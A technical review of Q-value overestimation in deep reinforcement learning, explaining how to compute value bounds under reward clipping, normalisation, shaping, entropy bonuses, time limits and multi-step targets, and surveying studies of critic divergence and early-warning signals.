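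*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which uneven overestimation leads the agent the wrong way. The agent first goes left or right, then chooses among several actions with normally distributed rewards. The average reward is slightly above zero on the left and slightly below zero on the right, so going left is better.

Suppose there are ten actions on each side. Payouts on the left average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and payouts on the right average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. After 25 tries of every action, the highest of the ten averages is about 0.13 on the left and 0.21 on the right. The agent therefore goes right and loses 0.1 per episode on average instead of gaining 0.1. Its estimate is only about 0.3 too high for the right side, but it is nearly correct for the left. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so halving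 it takes four times as many.

An upward shift also has to be the same in every state to be harmless. Otherwise, bootstrapping carries the differences back to earlier states, and the agent learns to prefer actions that lead to the more inflated states. Van Hasselt and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and considered uniform errors unlikely in practice.

Bootstrapping can make errors differ between actions even when every fit overshoots by the same amount. Suppose each fit is 0.5 too high. The target for an action that ends the episode contains no estimate, so its Q-value is only 0.5 too high. For an action with a long future, the errors add up to almost 50 at γ = 0.99. If ending the episode is worth 10 and continuing is worth 5, the agent will estimate them at 10.5 and nearly 55, and will choose to continue. Both estimates are below the bound of 100, so the check would miss an error that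 changes the agent's choice.

### Does less overestimation mean better behaviour?

Özalp's algorithm lowers the training targets by an adjustable amount, which let him test how bias affects scores. In Hopper, scores rose from 1,132 with no reduction to 3,364 with the largest one, but in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, they fell from 266 to −78. He found that the best reduction varied across nine tasks, with some agents doing poorly when their estimates stayed too high and others when their estimates became too low.

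*Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) gives another reason to treat overestimation and performance separately. It describes a version of TD3 with greedier training targets, which should raise the value estimates. Performance improved as the targets became greedier, but most of the gain came without any increase in overestimation. On several walking and running tasks, most of the improvement came at settings with negligible or no overestimation.

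Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation much less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the error. But underestimation can also prevent an agent from finding a better policy. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two states and γ = 0.99. In the first state, every action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to that state, so its value is 100. In the second, the agent can either stay, which gives a reward of 1.1 per step and has a value of 110, or move to the first state, which gives a reward of 1 and has a value of 100.

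Every fit included an added random error of up to 1 in either direction. The gap of 10 between staying and moving is far larger than these errors, so an agent that already values staying correctly will keep doing so. But if its estimate for staying is close to 100, the errors make it move about 38 percent of the time. Staying is then worth little more than moving, because the agent will probably leave soon. The estimated value of the state can settle at 100.16 instead of 110.

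A policy with this mixture of staying and moving earns exactly that value on average, so comparing the value with the policy's returns would show no bias. The value is also well below the bound of 110, yet the agent keeps making the wrong choice. Detecting the mistake requires comparing the two actions. With a simulator, a researcher can restore the same state before trying each action, then stay for the rest of the run. Staying at every step earns 110, while moving first earns 100.

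## When does the bound describe a different reward or episode from the one being learned?

The value bound applies to an estimate only if both refer to the same rewards, discount factor and rules for ending episodes. Training code often changes these, for example by clipping rewards, adding bonuses or cutting episodes short. A bound computed for the original task can then be too low, which causes false alarms, or too high, which hides overestimation.

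The training target determines the right bound. If every step gives the maximum reward R_max, the largest possible value B satisfies B = R_max + γB, so B = R_max/(1−γ). When the code adds a term to the target or changes the discounting, the same change to this equation gives the new bound.

### Clipped rewards and repeated frames

Atari agents usually learn from clipped, discounted rewards, while game scores are neither clipped nor discounted. In the 2018 experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, the best combination of settings averaged 797,776 points per episode in Atlantis, although no true Q-value could exceed 100. An estimate of 5,000 would be 50 times the bound, even though it is far below that score.

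The opposite mistake would be to treat a positive Q-value in Double Dunk as evidence of overestimation just because the same combination averaged −10.2 points there. An agent that loses the game overall can still be about to score.

Most Atari agents repeat each action for four frames. If the code adds up the four rewards and then clips the sum to at most 1, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 100. If it clips each frame's reward first and then adds them, one decision can yield a reward of 4 and the bound is 400. An estimate of 150 proves an error in the first case but not in the second.

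The discount factor also has to refer to the same step as the reward. If each decision lasts four frames, a discount of 0.99 per frame is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, per decision. With a maximum reward of 1 per decision, the bound is then about 25.4, and a check against 100 would miss every violation between 25.4 and 100.

### Shifted and negative rewards

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies the bound by the same constant, but adding a constant to them can change the bound much more. If the reward is 0 when the goal is met and −1 otherwise, adding 1 to every reward raises the upper bound from 0 to 100 at γ = 0.99.

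Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents two reward schemes for CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The default scheme gives a reward of 1 on every step. The alternative gives −1 on the step when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and 0 on every other step. All true values under the alternative scheme lie between −1 and 0, so a researcher who kept the default scheme's bound of 100 would miss almost any overestimate.

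Negative rewards also make absolute values hard to interpret. *Elastic Step DQN* (Ly, Dazeley and colleagues, 2022) treated absolute Q-values above 100 as overestimates in three control tasks. One was Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, so true values lie between −100 and −1. A version of DQN that added up three rewards before bootstrapping had an average absolute Q-value of 98.6, just below the threshold. Its average return was −880.8 with a limit of 1,000 steps, so it rarely reached the goal quickly. If its estimates were negative, as the rewards suggest, they were roughly right despite being close to the threshold.

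Ordinary DQN had an average absolute value of 1,803 in the same task. Its estimates were certainly wrong, but the absolute value doesn't show whether they were far too high or far too low. Ly and colleagues found that runs with larger absolute values tended to earn more, and concluded that overestimation doesn't guarantee poor performance. The conclusion may be right, but the Mountain Car result supports it only if the large values were positive. Recording the signed maximum and comparing it with −1 would have shown whether the estimates were too high.

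### Reward scales that move during training

Some agents divide every reward by a running measure of how much returns vary. Farama Foundation's *Reward Wrappers* describes one such tool, NormalizeReward, which divides by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards. If that standard deviation is σ, the reward ceiling is R_max/σ and the bound is

R_max/(σ(1−γ))

With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 when σ is 0.5 and 10 when σ is 10. A researcher who keeps using 100 would get false alarms in the first case and miss violations in the second.

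Rare rewards can make the bound extremely large. Suppose an agent takes 9,999 steps without a reward and then earns 1. If the running statistics weight all 10,000 steps equally and include the latest one, σ is about 0.01. The normalised reward is then about 100, and the bound at that moment is 10,000.

If the code normalises rewards before storing them in the replay buffer, that reward of 100 stays in the training data long after σ has risen. The bound must then use the smallest σ that applied to any transition still in the buffer.

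If the buffer stores raw rewards and the code normalises each batch, the current σ gives the right bound, but the network's estimates may lag behind changes in σ. For example, if an estimate of 60 is accurate when σ = 1 and σ then rises to 2, the true value falls to 30 and the bound to 50. The estimate now exceeds the bound and triggers the check, but the error comes from the change of scale and should shrink as training continues.

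Logging σ beside each maximum makes these cases easier to recognise. NormalizeReward can also stop updating its statistics, which fixes the bound from then on. Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library, has a similar normaliser with a separate limit on reward size. With a limit of 10 and γ = 0.99, a bound of 1,000 would hold throughout training, although it may be very loose.

### Exploration bonuses and shaping

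An exploration bonus is an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. If the bonus never exceeds b and the code adds it to the reward in the target, the bound becomes (R_max + b)/(1−γ). For example, with R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1/√n on the nth visit to a state is at most 0.1, which raises the bound from 100 to 110. An estimate of 105 would trigger a false alarm if checked against the old bound.

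The new bound is loose, because an agent in a small environment eventually runs out of new states to visit. Some agents learn separate Q-values for the task reward and the bonus, so you can compare each with its own bound, here 100 and 10. A bonus based on another network's prediction error may have no maximum unless the code clips it. If the bonus affects only the choice of action and not the target, the original bound still applies.

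Shaping adds rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. In potential-based shaping, the researcher chooses a function Φ that measures progress, and each step earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extras are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Each later potential term, such as γΦ(s₁) or γ²Φ(s₂), is added once and subtracted once. If Φ is bounded and equals 0 in terminal states, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every action's Q-value in state s therefore shifts by −Φ(s), and the upper bound changes from B to B − Φ(s).

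Suppose B = 100 and Φ is minus the number of moves to the goal. Twenty moves from the goal, Φ is −20 and the bound is 120, so an estimate of 110 doesn't prove an error. With a different Φ that equals 30 in some state, the bound there is 70, and a check against 100 would miss an estimate of 90. The simplest correction is to add Φ(s) to each estimate and compare the result with the original bound.

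Using the largest shaped reward as the new ceiling also gives a valid bound, but a looser one. With distances of up to 20, a move towards the goal earns at most an extra 20 − 0.99 × 19 = 1.19, so the ceiling is 2.19 and the bound is 219, compared with 120 from the exact calculation.

### Ceilings guessed from observed rewards

A researcher who doesn't know the reward ceiling may use the largest reward in the training log, which may be below the true ceiling but never above it. In the *MinAtar* (2019) version of Seaquest, an agent that never learns to surface with six divers receives only rewards of 1, so the bound would be set at 100 instead of 1,000. The DQN agents that Ly and colleagues trained on this game averaged less than 1 point per episode, so their logs could easily have contained few or no surfacing rewards.

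Even a long log may not contain a rare reward. If the largest reward has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on each step, it has a 37 percent chance of never occurring in 100,000 steps. The observed maximum also tends to rise as the agent improves, so a violation early in training may disappear later because the initial ceiling was too low. Adamczyk and colleagues assume that a full replay buffer gives accurate reward extremes, but this is reasonable only if the agent has already found the largest reward, so it is safer to take the extremes from the environment's rules.

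### Entropy bonuses in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) pays the agent for acting unpredictably. Its target is

y = r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action drawn from the policy π, and the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The average of −log π(a′|s′) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly.

Suppose every step pays R_max and the entropy is always at its maximum, H_max. The largest value then satisfies

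B = R_max + γ(B + αH_max)

and therefore

B = (R_max + γαH_max)/(1−γ)

This assumes that B is not negative, so that ending an episode early can't beat it. The bonus is multiplied by γ because a Q-value describes an action the agent has already chosen, so the first bonus comes one step later.

For continuous actions, π is a probability density. The average of log(1/π) is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/π, because the logarithm is concave. The average of 1/π is at most the volume of the action space, because multiplying 1/π by the density π and integrating gives the volume of the region where π is positive. A uniform policy attains this bound, so H_max is the logarithm of the action space's volume.

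A robot with six action dimensions, each from −1 to 1, has an action space of volume 2⁶. Its maximum entropy is 6 log 2, or 4.16. With α = 0.2, the bonus averages at most 0.83 per step. At R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is

(1 + 0.99 × 0.83)/0.01 ≈ 182

A researcher who used the ordinary bound of 100 could mistake a correct estimate of 150 for an overestimate.

The bound also depends on the units of the actions. If each dimension ran from −2 to 2 and the code computed the density in those units, the bound would be about 265. It would stay at 182 if the code computed the density between −1 and 1 and stretched the actions afterwards. For an agent with 18 discrete actions, the maximum entropy is log 18, and the bound at the same temperature is 157. Some implementations adjust the temperature α automatically during training. The robot's bound would be about 512 at α = 1, so the researcher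 needs to log α along with the Q-values.

The raised bound applies to Q-values, which are averages, not to individual training targets. An action whose density is a thousandth of the uniform density contributes a bonus of 2.2, above the limit of 0.83 on the average bonus. Sampling one such action can push a target above the bound of 182 even when every estimate is correct.

Entropy can also be negative for continuous actions. If the policy is uniform over a tenth of each dimension's range, the entropy is 6 log 0.2, or −9.66, and the entropy bonus becomes a penalty of 1.93 per step. An agent that earned 1 on every step would then have a true soft value of about −91. An estimate of 50 would be about 141 too high but still below both bounds, 100 and 182. It would even look too low compared with the plain discounted return of 100. Returns compared with SAC's Q-values therefore have to include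 the entropy terms.

Hiraoka used a target with an entropy bonus for robots that receive 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, but computed the upper bound of 0 from the task rewards alone. When the bonus is positive, a robot that stays at the goal has a soft value above 0. Some of the excess over the bound that he observed could therefore have come from the bonus. His simplified algorithm has no entropy term, so 0 is the right bound for it.

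Entropy regularisation doesn't always raise the bound. Adamczyk and colleagues penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy π₀, in proportion to log(π/π₀). The average penalty is never negative, so R_max/(1−γ) remains a valid upper bound. With a uniform π₀ over 18 actions, subtracting this penalty is the same as adding SAC's entropy bonus and subtracting α log 18 at each step. In a task that never ends, the two kinds of agent can therefore prefer the same actions even though their Q-values differ by 57 at α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99.

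### Rescaled network outputs

Some networks don't output Q-values in reward units. PopArt, for example, normalises the training targets, so the network outputs a number z that stands for the Q-value σz + μ, where μ and σ track the mean and spread of the targets. With μ = 30 and σ = 20, an output of 4 means a Q-value of 110. This violates a bound of 100, but comparing the raw output with the bound would not detect it.

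Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to keep the Q-values the same when converted to reward units. The bound in reward units also stays the same, so PopArt is easier to monitor than reward normalisation, which changes the quantity the agent is learning.

The transformed Bellman operator compresses large values with a function such as

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

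The network learns a transformed value, h(Q), instead of Q. A bound of 100 becomes h(100) = 10.05, so an output of 15, which corresponds to a Q-value of about 196, violates it. Because h is increasing, the researcher can check for violations either by converting outputs back to Q-values or by comparing them directly with h(B), where B is the original bound. However, the size of the excess is only meaningful in reward units.

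When outcomes are random, the compression lowers the estimate. If an action returns 0 or 100 with equal probability and then ends the episode, its true value is 50. The network learns the average of h(0) and h(100), which is 5.02, and this converts back to only 31.6. This reduction can offset some overestimation and keep the converted value below the bound.

### CartPole and the missing clock

Gymnasium's standard CartPole cuts episodes off after 500 steps. If that limit is part of the task, the bound with k steps left is 100(1 − 0.99ᵏ) at γ = 0.99, which is 99.3 at the start and 9.6 with ten steps left.

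The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the time. An upright pole in the middle of the track looks the same on step 10 and step 490, so the network has to give the same Q-values at both steps.

If training bootstraps at the time limit, the network of an agent that balances well may predict nearly 100 throughout the episode. That is correct for balancing without a time limit, but with ten steps left it is about 90 more than the agent can still earn in the episode. At that point, an estimate of 99 would pass a check against the full-episode bound of 99.3 but fail one against the ten-step bound of 9.6. The failure would indicate a real overestimate if the task ends at 500 steps, but it would be a false alarm if the researcher wants the agent to balance indefinitely.

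Now suppose training treats the time limit as the end of the task. If the agent always reaches the limit and training samples every step equally often, one target in 500 is just 1 and the others are 1 + 0.99V. A network with a single estimate V for all of them settles at

V = 1 + 0.99 × (499/500) × V, so V ≈ 83.5

This estimate is about 16 too low at the start and 74 too high with ten steps left. The true values average 80.3, so comparing predictions with returns would show an average overestimate of about 3, even though this example has no noise or maximisation bias.

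Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same flattening in a similar task with a limit of 1,000 steps. They trained PPO, which learns state values alongside a policy. Its value estimate was almost constant over the episode when the network had no information about time. After they added the remaining time to its inputs, the network learned the correct decline. With that input, a researcher can compare each estimate with the bound for the time left.

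Short step limits affect the bound most. In the older CartPole, which stopped after 200 steps, the bound at the start of an episode was 86.6. If reaching that limit ended the task, an estimate of 95 would be too high, but with a 500-step limit it could be correct.

### Truncation treated as termination

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways for an episode to stop. Termination happens when the episode reaches a particular state, such as a fallen pole, and the value afterwards is 0. Truncation is an arbitrary cutoff, such as a time limit, and the target should include an estimate of the final state's value. Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, didn't clearly separate the two, so older code may treat every time limit as termination.

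Whether the end of an episode is treated as termination or truncation changes what the agent should do, as well as the values. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash moments later. If the finish line truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

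Pardo and colleagues showed how far the values can differ in a small grid. One goal was worth 50 and another 20, each move cost 1, and staying still cost nothing. Episodes lasted at most three steps, and γ was 0.99. They trained tabular Q-learning on random actions without telling the agent the time, and treated the limit as termination. From a cell that isn't next to a goal, a third of the moves hit the limit, so the value of the cell is

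−1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (the best neighbour's value)

The cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. For cells two, three and four moves away, the formula gives 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0. The agent can't reach the goal from the last of these cells in three steps, so if the smaller goal is also out of reach, the best return is 0, from staying still. Without a time limit, the same cell would be worth 44.6. The learned value of 12 is therefore too high for the three-step task and too low for the task without a time limit, and it is below the bound of 49 in both.

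Pardo and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input and the target should stop at the limit. If the limit only serves to restart training from varied positions, the target should bootstrap there. With the second method, their simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes and learned to hop for at least a million steps. The bound for such an agent should assume no time limit, because its Q-values include rewards far beyond any episode it has experienced.

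Treating time limits as termination is especially problematic with a replay buffer. How often a state coincides with a timeout depends on the agent's behavior, so old transitions produce a different mix of terminal and bootstrapped targets from new ones. Q-values may drift because that mix changes.

Code that bootstraps at a time limit must also use the episode's true final observation. Many environments reset automatically, so the observation they return at the end of an episode belongs to the next one. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library of environments and algorithms, stores the true final observation separately for this reason. Suppose time runs out while an agent is stuck in a dead end worth 0, and the starting state is worth 60. If the code bootstraps from the returned observation, the target is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 instead of 0. The network learns that dead ends are valuable because they lead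 to a restart. Every estimate can still stay below the bound of 100, so checking against the bound may not detect the error.

In Atari games, the code can end training episodes when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. Nagarajan and colleagues ended them only when the game was over. If episodes end when a life is lost, Q-values cover only the current life, so any returns compared with them must stop there too. For example, if the agent earns a discounted return of 5 before losing a life and 12 over the whole game, an estimate of 10 is 5 too high, but it would look 2 too low compared with the whole-game return.

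### Multi-step targets and changing discount factors

A target with n real rewards is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿQ

Correct multi-step targets leave the bound unchanged, but discounting mistakes can push estimates above it. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the bound is 100. If ten-step targets bootstrap with γ instead of γ¹⁰, estimates can rise to 956. If the code uses γ¹⁰ correctly but doesn't discount the ten rewards, estimates can settle at 104.6. In both cases the check detects a programming error. A ratio of estimate to bound that levels off at 1.046 would strongly suggest the second one.

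Stored multi-step rewards can also mislead a researcher who takes the maximum reward from the replay buffer, because the bound requires the maximum single-step reward. In CartPole, the Elastic Step DQN agent sometimes added up as many as 297 rewards before storing a transition. The discounted sum of 297 rewards of 1 is about 95. A researcher who mistook 95 for the largest single-step reward would get a bound of 9,500, and the check would miss nearly all overestimation.

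Some agents raise the discount factor γ during training, which raises the bound from 33 at γ = 0.97 to 333 at γ = 0.997. Each maximum Q-value should therefore be divided by the bound for the discount factor in use when it was recorded. Dividing the whole curve by 333 would hide early violations, and dividing it by 33 would flag correct later estimates as violations. If γ falls instead, estimates learned with the higher value may exceed the new bound until further training lowers them.

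The discount factor can also vary between states. Using the highest discount factor gives a safe bound if it is below 1, but the true limit may be much lower. For example, if the discount factor alternates between 0.9 and 0.99 and every reward is 1, the highest true Q-value is about 18.3, while the bound calculated with 0.99 is 100.

### Mismatches and corrections

| Mismatch | Likely misreading | Correction |
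|---|---|---|
| Unclipped rewards or game scores | Missed alarm | Use clipped, discounted rewards |
| Clipping each frame before adding | False alarm | Multiply the ceiling by the number of frames |
| Absolute values with negative rewards | Underestimates look like overestimates | Compare signed values with the upper bound |
| Running reward normalisation | Either | Log the scale, or fix a reward limit |
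| Exploration bonus in the target | False alarm | Add the largest bonus to the ceiling |
| Potential-based shaping | Either | Add Φ(s) to each estimate |
| Ceiling taken from observed rewards | False alarm | Take it from the environment's rules |
| SAC's entropy bonus | Usually a false alarm | Add γαH_max/(1−γ) to the bound |
| Rescaled network outputs | Usually a missed alarm | Convert to reward units |
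| Time limit is part of the task, but the agent has no clock | Missed alarm near the end | Add the remaining time as an input |
| Target bootstraps at the limit, but the bound stops there | False alarm | Use the bound without a time limit |
| Multi-step sums taken for single rewards | Missed alarm | Use the largest single-step reward |
| Changing discount factor | Either | Recompute the bound for each interval |

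## What can be checked in continuous control, where the reward ceiling is often unknown?

In continuous control, an agent sets quantities such as the torques on a robot's joints instead of picking from a short list of actions. Researchers mostly study it in simulation, and two families of tasks are common. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the reward per step is at most 1, so the value bound is easy to compute. In the standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks, the reward rises with the robot's speed and has no stated maximum.

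### The same robot with and without a ceiling

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) keeps rewards between 0 and 1 in every domain except one, which it leaves out of the benchmark set. The tasks have no terminal states. Episodes stop after 1,000 steps, but agents should learn as if they continued, so the upper bound on Q-values at γ = 0.99 is 100 at every step.

Total scores run from 0 to 1,000, but *dm_control* (2020) warns that a perfect score is usually unachievable. The Q-value bound of 100 is therefore loose in most of these tasks.

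Both families include a running cheetah. In the Control Suite, its reward is its speed in metres per second divided by 10, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. In Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the reward is the speed minus a small penalty for large torques. A cheetah that runs at 15 m/s forever has a value of 100 in the Control Suite and nearly 1,500 in *Half Cheetah*.

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* describes a two-legged robot that earns 1 per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a torque penalty of at most 0.006. The reward ceiling is therefore about 1 plus the highest speed the robot can reach in one step. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a lurch of only 2 centimetres counts as 2.5 m/s.

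A limit on sustained speed is easier to defend. Let X_k be the distance covered after k steps of length Δ, and suppose it never exceeds VkΔ + D, where V is a sustained speed and D allows for lurches. The speed on step k is (X_k − X_{k−1})/Δ. Collecting the terms that contain each X_k gives

discounted sum of speeds = ((1−γ)/Δ)(X₁ + γX₂ + γ²X₃ + …) ≤ V/(1−γ) + D/Δ

With V = 10 m/s, D = 0.1 m and γ = 0.99, this is 1,012.5. The bonus for staying upright adds at most 100, so the bound is about 1,110. This bound depends on the assumption that the walker can't average more than 10 m/s, roughly the pace of a world-class 100-metre sprint. Capping the reward in the training code would guarantee a bound, but it would change the task if the walker reached the cap.

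We can also use the formula in reverse, to find the average reward per step that a Q-value implies. At γ = 0.99, a Q-value of 10,000 is correct only if the agent can earn a discount-weighted average reward of 100 per step. The walker would have to move at about 99 m/s to earn that, so we can reject the estimate without knowing the exact reward ceiling.

Moving an experiment to the Control Suite gives an exact bound, but it can change how well an algorithm performs. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained the same algorithms on both versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot. SAC solved the standard version but struggled in the Control Suite. Two other algorithms matched or beat SAC on the standard version but earned no reward in the Control Suite. Accurate values in one version are therefore weak evidence about the other.

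### Divergence on the training data

Robot data is hard to collect, so researchers often make many gradient updates per environment step. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues studied an extreme case in the Control Suite. They collected 1,000 random samples from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then trained SAC on those samples alone for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before starting normal training.

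The average Q-values were reasonable at first but then diverged drastically. More updates led to larger values and a longer delay before the agent began to learn. Some agents recovered once new data contradicted the inflated estimates, but this took many samples.

An earlier explanation for such failures was that agents overfit their first experiences. An overfitted network should estimate values accurately on its training data and poorly elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues found inflated values on the training data, which suggests that the network failed to fit even the transitions it had seen.

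They suspected that the divergence began with actions missing from the data. SAC's targets can use value estimates for such actions, and no stored reward corrects those estimates. To test this, they added a penalty that kept the policy close to the stored actions. Divergence became much smaller but didn't disappear.

The Adam optimiser made the divergence worse. Adam divides a running average of past gradients (the first moment) by the square root of a running average of squared gradients (the second moment). Divergence almost vanished with plain gradient descent and ordinary momentum, but it was even larger with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's second moment and drops the first. This suggests that the second moment was responsible, although the result held with only one type of activation function. With another, the policy network diverged under plain gradient descent.

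SAC already used the smaller of two critics' estimates, so that standard remedy for maximisation bias wasn't enough. Weight decay and dropout helped only partly. What worked was dividing the critic's last hidden features by their length, so that the feature vector φ always has length 1. The Q-value is the product of φ and the final layer's weights w, so

|Q| = |φ · w| ≤ ‖w‖

Earlier layers can then no longer inflate the estimate by producing larger features. The limit on the estimate, ‖w‖, can still grow during training, so it isn't the theoretical Q-value bound. But the Q-values no longer diverged, even after 100,000 updates on the 1,000 samples.

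Divergence also occurred in ordinary training. When five SAC agents were trained to make a humanoid run, with 32 updates per environment step, their Q-values diverged at unpredictable times, not just early on. In some other tasks, Q-values diverged with only one update per step. Tasks with small, uninformative early rewards seemed especially prone to divergence.

A critic can overestimate values even when safeguards keep it from diverging. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, used such a critic to train a simulated dog to walk. Overestimation grew as they increased the number of updates per step from 1 to 8 to 16, and severe early overestimation took a long time to fade.

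They also tested how well the critic handled untried actions. They held back 5 percent of the transitions from training, restored the simulator to each of those states and took the action the current policy would choose. The gap between the critic's estimate and its target was larger for these actions than for the held-back ones. The early overestimation disappeared when they replaced 5 percent of each training batch with transitions that a learned model predicted for the policy's own actions. Using random actions in the model instead barely improved performance.

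A small gap between a Q-value estimate and its target doesn't rule out a large error. If every Q-value is 50 too high, the target is 49.5 too high at γ = 0.99, and the gap is only 0.5.

### The one-tenth rule

Hussing and colleagues checked whether Q-values were plausible by comparing their average with the undiscounted return. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, the average Q-value should be about a tenth of that return, so an agent that scores 600 should have an average Q-value near 60.

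To see why, take an episode with T steps. The reward on step t counts in full towards the Q-value at step t, γ times towards the one before, and so on back to the start. Its total contribution to the episode's Q-values is

r_t(1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) = r_t(1−γᵗ)/(1−γ)

For all but the first few hundred steps, γᵗ is small at γ = 0.99, and the contribution is close to r_t/(1−γ). Adding up all the rewards and dividing by T gives

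average Q ≈ undiscounted return / (T(1−γ))

With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the denominator is 10. The reward doesn't have to be constant, but early rewards count for less. A reward of 1 on step 10 contributes 9.6 to the total, compared with nearly 100 for the same reward late in the episode.

The rule can catch errors that the bound misses. If an agent scores 200 and its average Q-value is 90, the estimates are about 70 too high on average, although 90 is below the bound of 100.

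It also doesn't require a reward ceiling, so it can be adapted to the MuJoCo tasks. But the fraction depends on the episode length and discount factor:

| Episode and discount factor | Average Q as a share of the return, if the cutoff ends the task | If the task continues after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, γ = 0.99 | 9% | 10% |
| 1,000 steps, γ = 0.999 | 37% | 100% |
| 100 steps, γ = 0.99 | 37% | 100% |

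These figures assume a constant reward. Bootstrapping at the end of a 1,000-step episode barely changes the expected average Q-value at γ = 0.99 but nearly triples it at γ = 0.999. The middle column applies to a walker that falls after 100 steps, because the fall ends the task.

Repeating each action twice leaves 500 decisions in a 1,000-step episode, so the expected share is a fifth instead of a tenth. The average must also cover whole episodes from the policy that produced the return. A replay buffer full of early falls can have a lower true average than the current policy's episodes, and SAC's entropy bonus can raise or lower the average. Like any comparison with returns, the rule can miss errors that cancel out across states.

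### Warning signs before the values explode

Some methods try to predict divergence from how the estimates are changing. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* derives one for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It compares how much an update raises the next state's estimate with how much it raises the estimate being trained. For a single transition, the measure is

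γ φ(next) · φ(current) − φ(current) · φ(current)

where φ lists how strongly each weight affects an estimate. A positive result means that the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, φ is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2, so the measure is 2γ − 1, the same factor that decided whether the weight grew.

For a whole dataset, the measure is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. In the experiments, a positive eigenvalue coincided with Q-values that later passed a million. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the theory also predicts that 1/Q falls linearly. Fitting a line to updates 450 to 500 of one run predicted collapse at update 605, which is when the network failed. The theory assumes the policy's preferred actions have settled, which is less likely while an agent is still collecting data.

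Bu and colleagues looked for a warning sign that takes less computation, in agents that do collect new data. They recorded 612 runs on five MuJoCo tasks, mostly with SAC, at 2, 4, 8 or 16 updates per environment step. Some runs repeated or continued others. The critics were deliberately fragile, with two hidden layers of 2,048 units each and no normalisation.

Their software stopped 157 runs, 155 because the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ and two because the mean absolute Q-value in a batch exceeded 10⁶. The loss adds the mean squared errors of two critics, so 10⁸ corresponds to a typical error of about 7,000 in each. When the loss reached this limit, the mean absolute Q-value was usually a few hundred thousand, so the limit of 10⁶ rarely had any effect.

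The warning signal is the slope of log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000, where |Q| is the mean absolute Q-value. For example, a slope of 0.16 per 1,000 steps means that |Q| grew by a factor of about 40 (10¹·⁶) over those 10,000 steps.

Bu and colleagues tested the signal on Walker2d and Ant (a four-legged robot) at four updates per step, where otherwise identical runs ended differently. By step 80,000, the software had stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs. They measured success by concordance, the share of comparable pairs in which the run with faster early growth was stopped first. Concordance was 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

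The signal was best at identifying the earliest failures. On Walker2d, concordance rose to 0.96 for pairs in which the first run stopped by step 40,000. The signal also came well before the software stopped the runs, as |Q| grew after step 15,000 by a further median factor of 122 on Walker2d and 389 on Ant. The share of inactive units in the network, another common warning sign, did no better than chance.

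The growth rate of |Q| isn't clearly better than |Q| itself. Runs began with similar values of |Q|, so the runs where it had grown fastest by step 15,000 also had the largest values. On Walker2d, the two measures had a correlation of 0.988 and distinguished stopped from surviving runs about equally well.

### How much computation the warning saves

Bu and colleagues then used the signal to abort runs at step 15,000. They chose a slope threshold on some Walker2d runs and tested it on the rest. A correct abort saved the steps the run would have taken before the software stopped it, while an unnecessary one counted as a loss of the full 80,000. The rule aborted 28 of the 64 runs, 22 of them correctly, and missed nine failures. This saved a net 444,109 steps, or 9.9 percent of the total. On 21 new seeds, with the threshold fixed in advance, the rule saved about a quarter of the steps that perfect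 foresight would have saved.

Finding the threshold takes far more steps than one experiment can save. The 64 calibration runs took about 4.5 million steps, and the median saving was 7,702 steps per later run, so it takes 584 further runs of the same set-up to save as many steps as calibration used.

The savings are also sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it by 5 percent turned the saving on Walker2d into a loss of 152,449 steps. Applying Ant's threshold to Walker2d would have aborted 57 of the 64 runs and lost 688,153 steps. For TD3 on Walker2d at 16 updates per step, the forecast was indistinguishable from chance.

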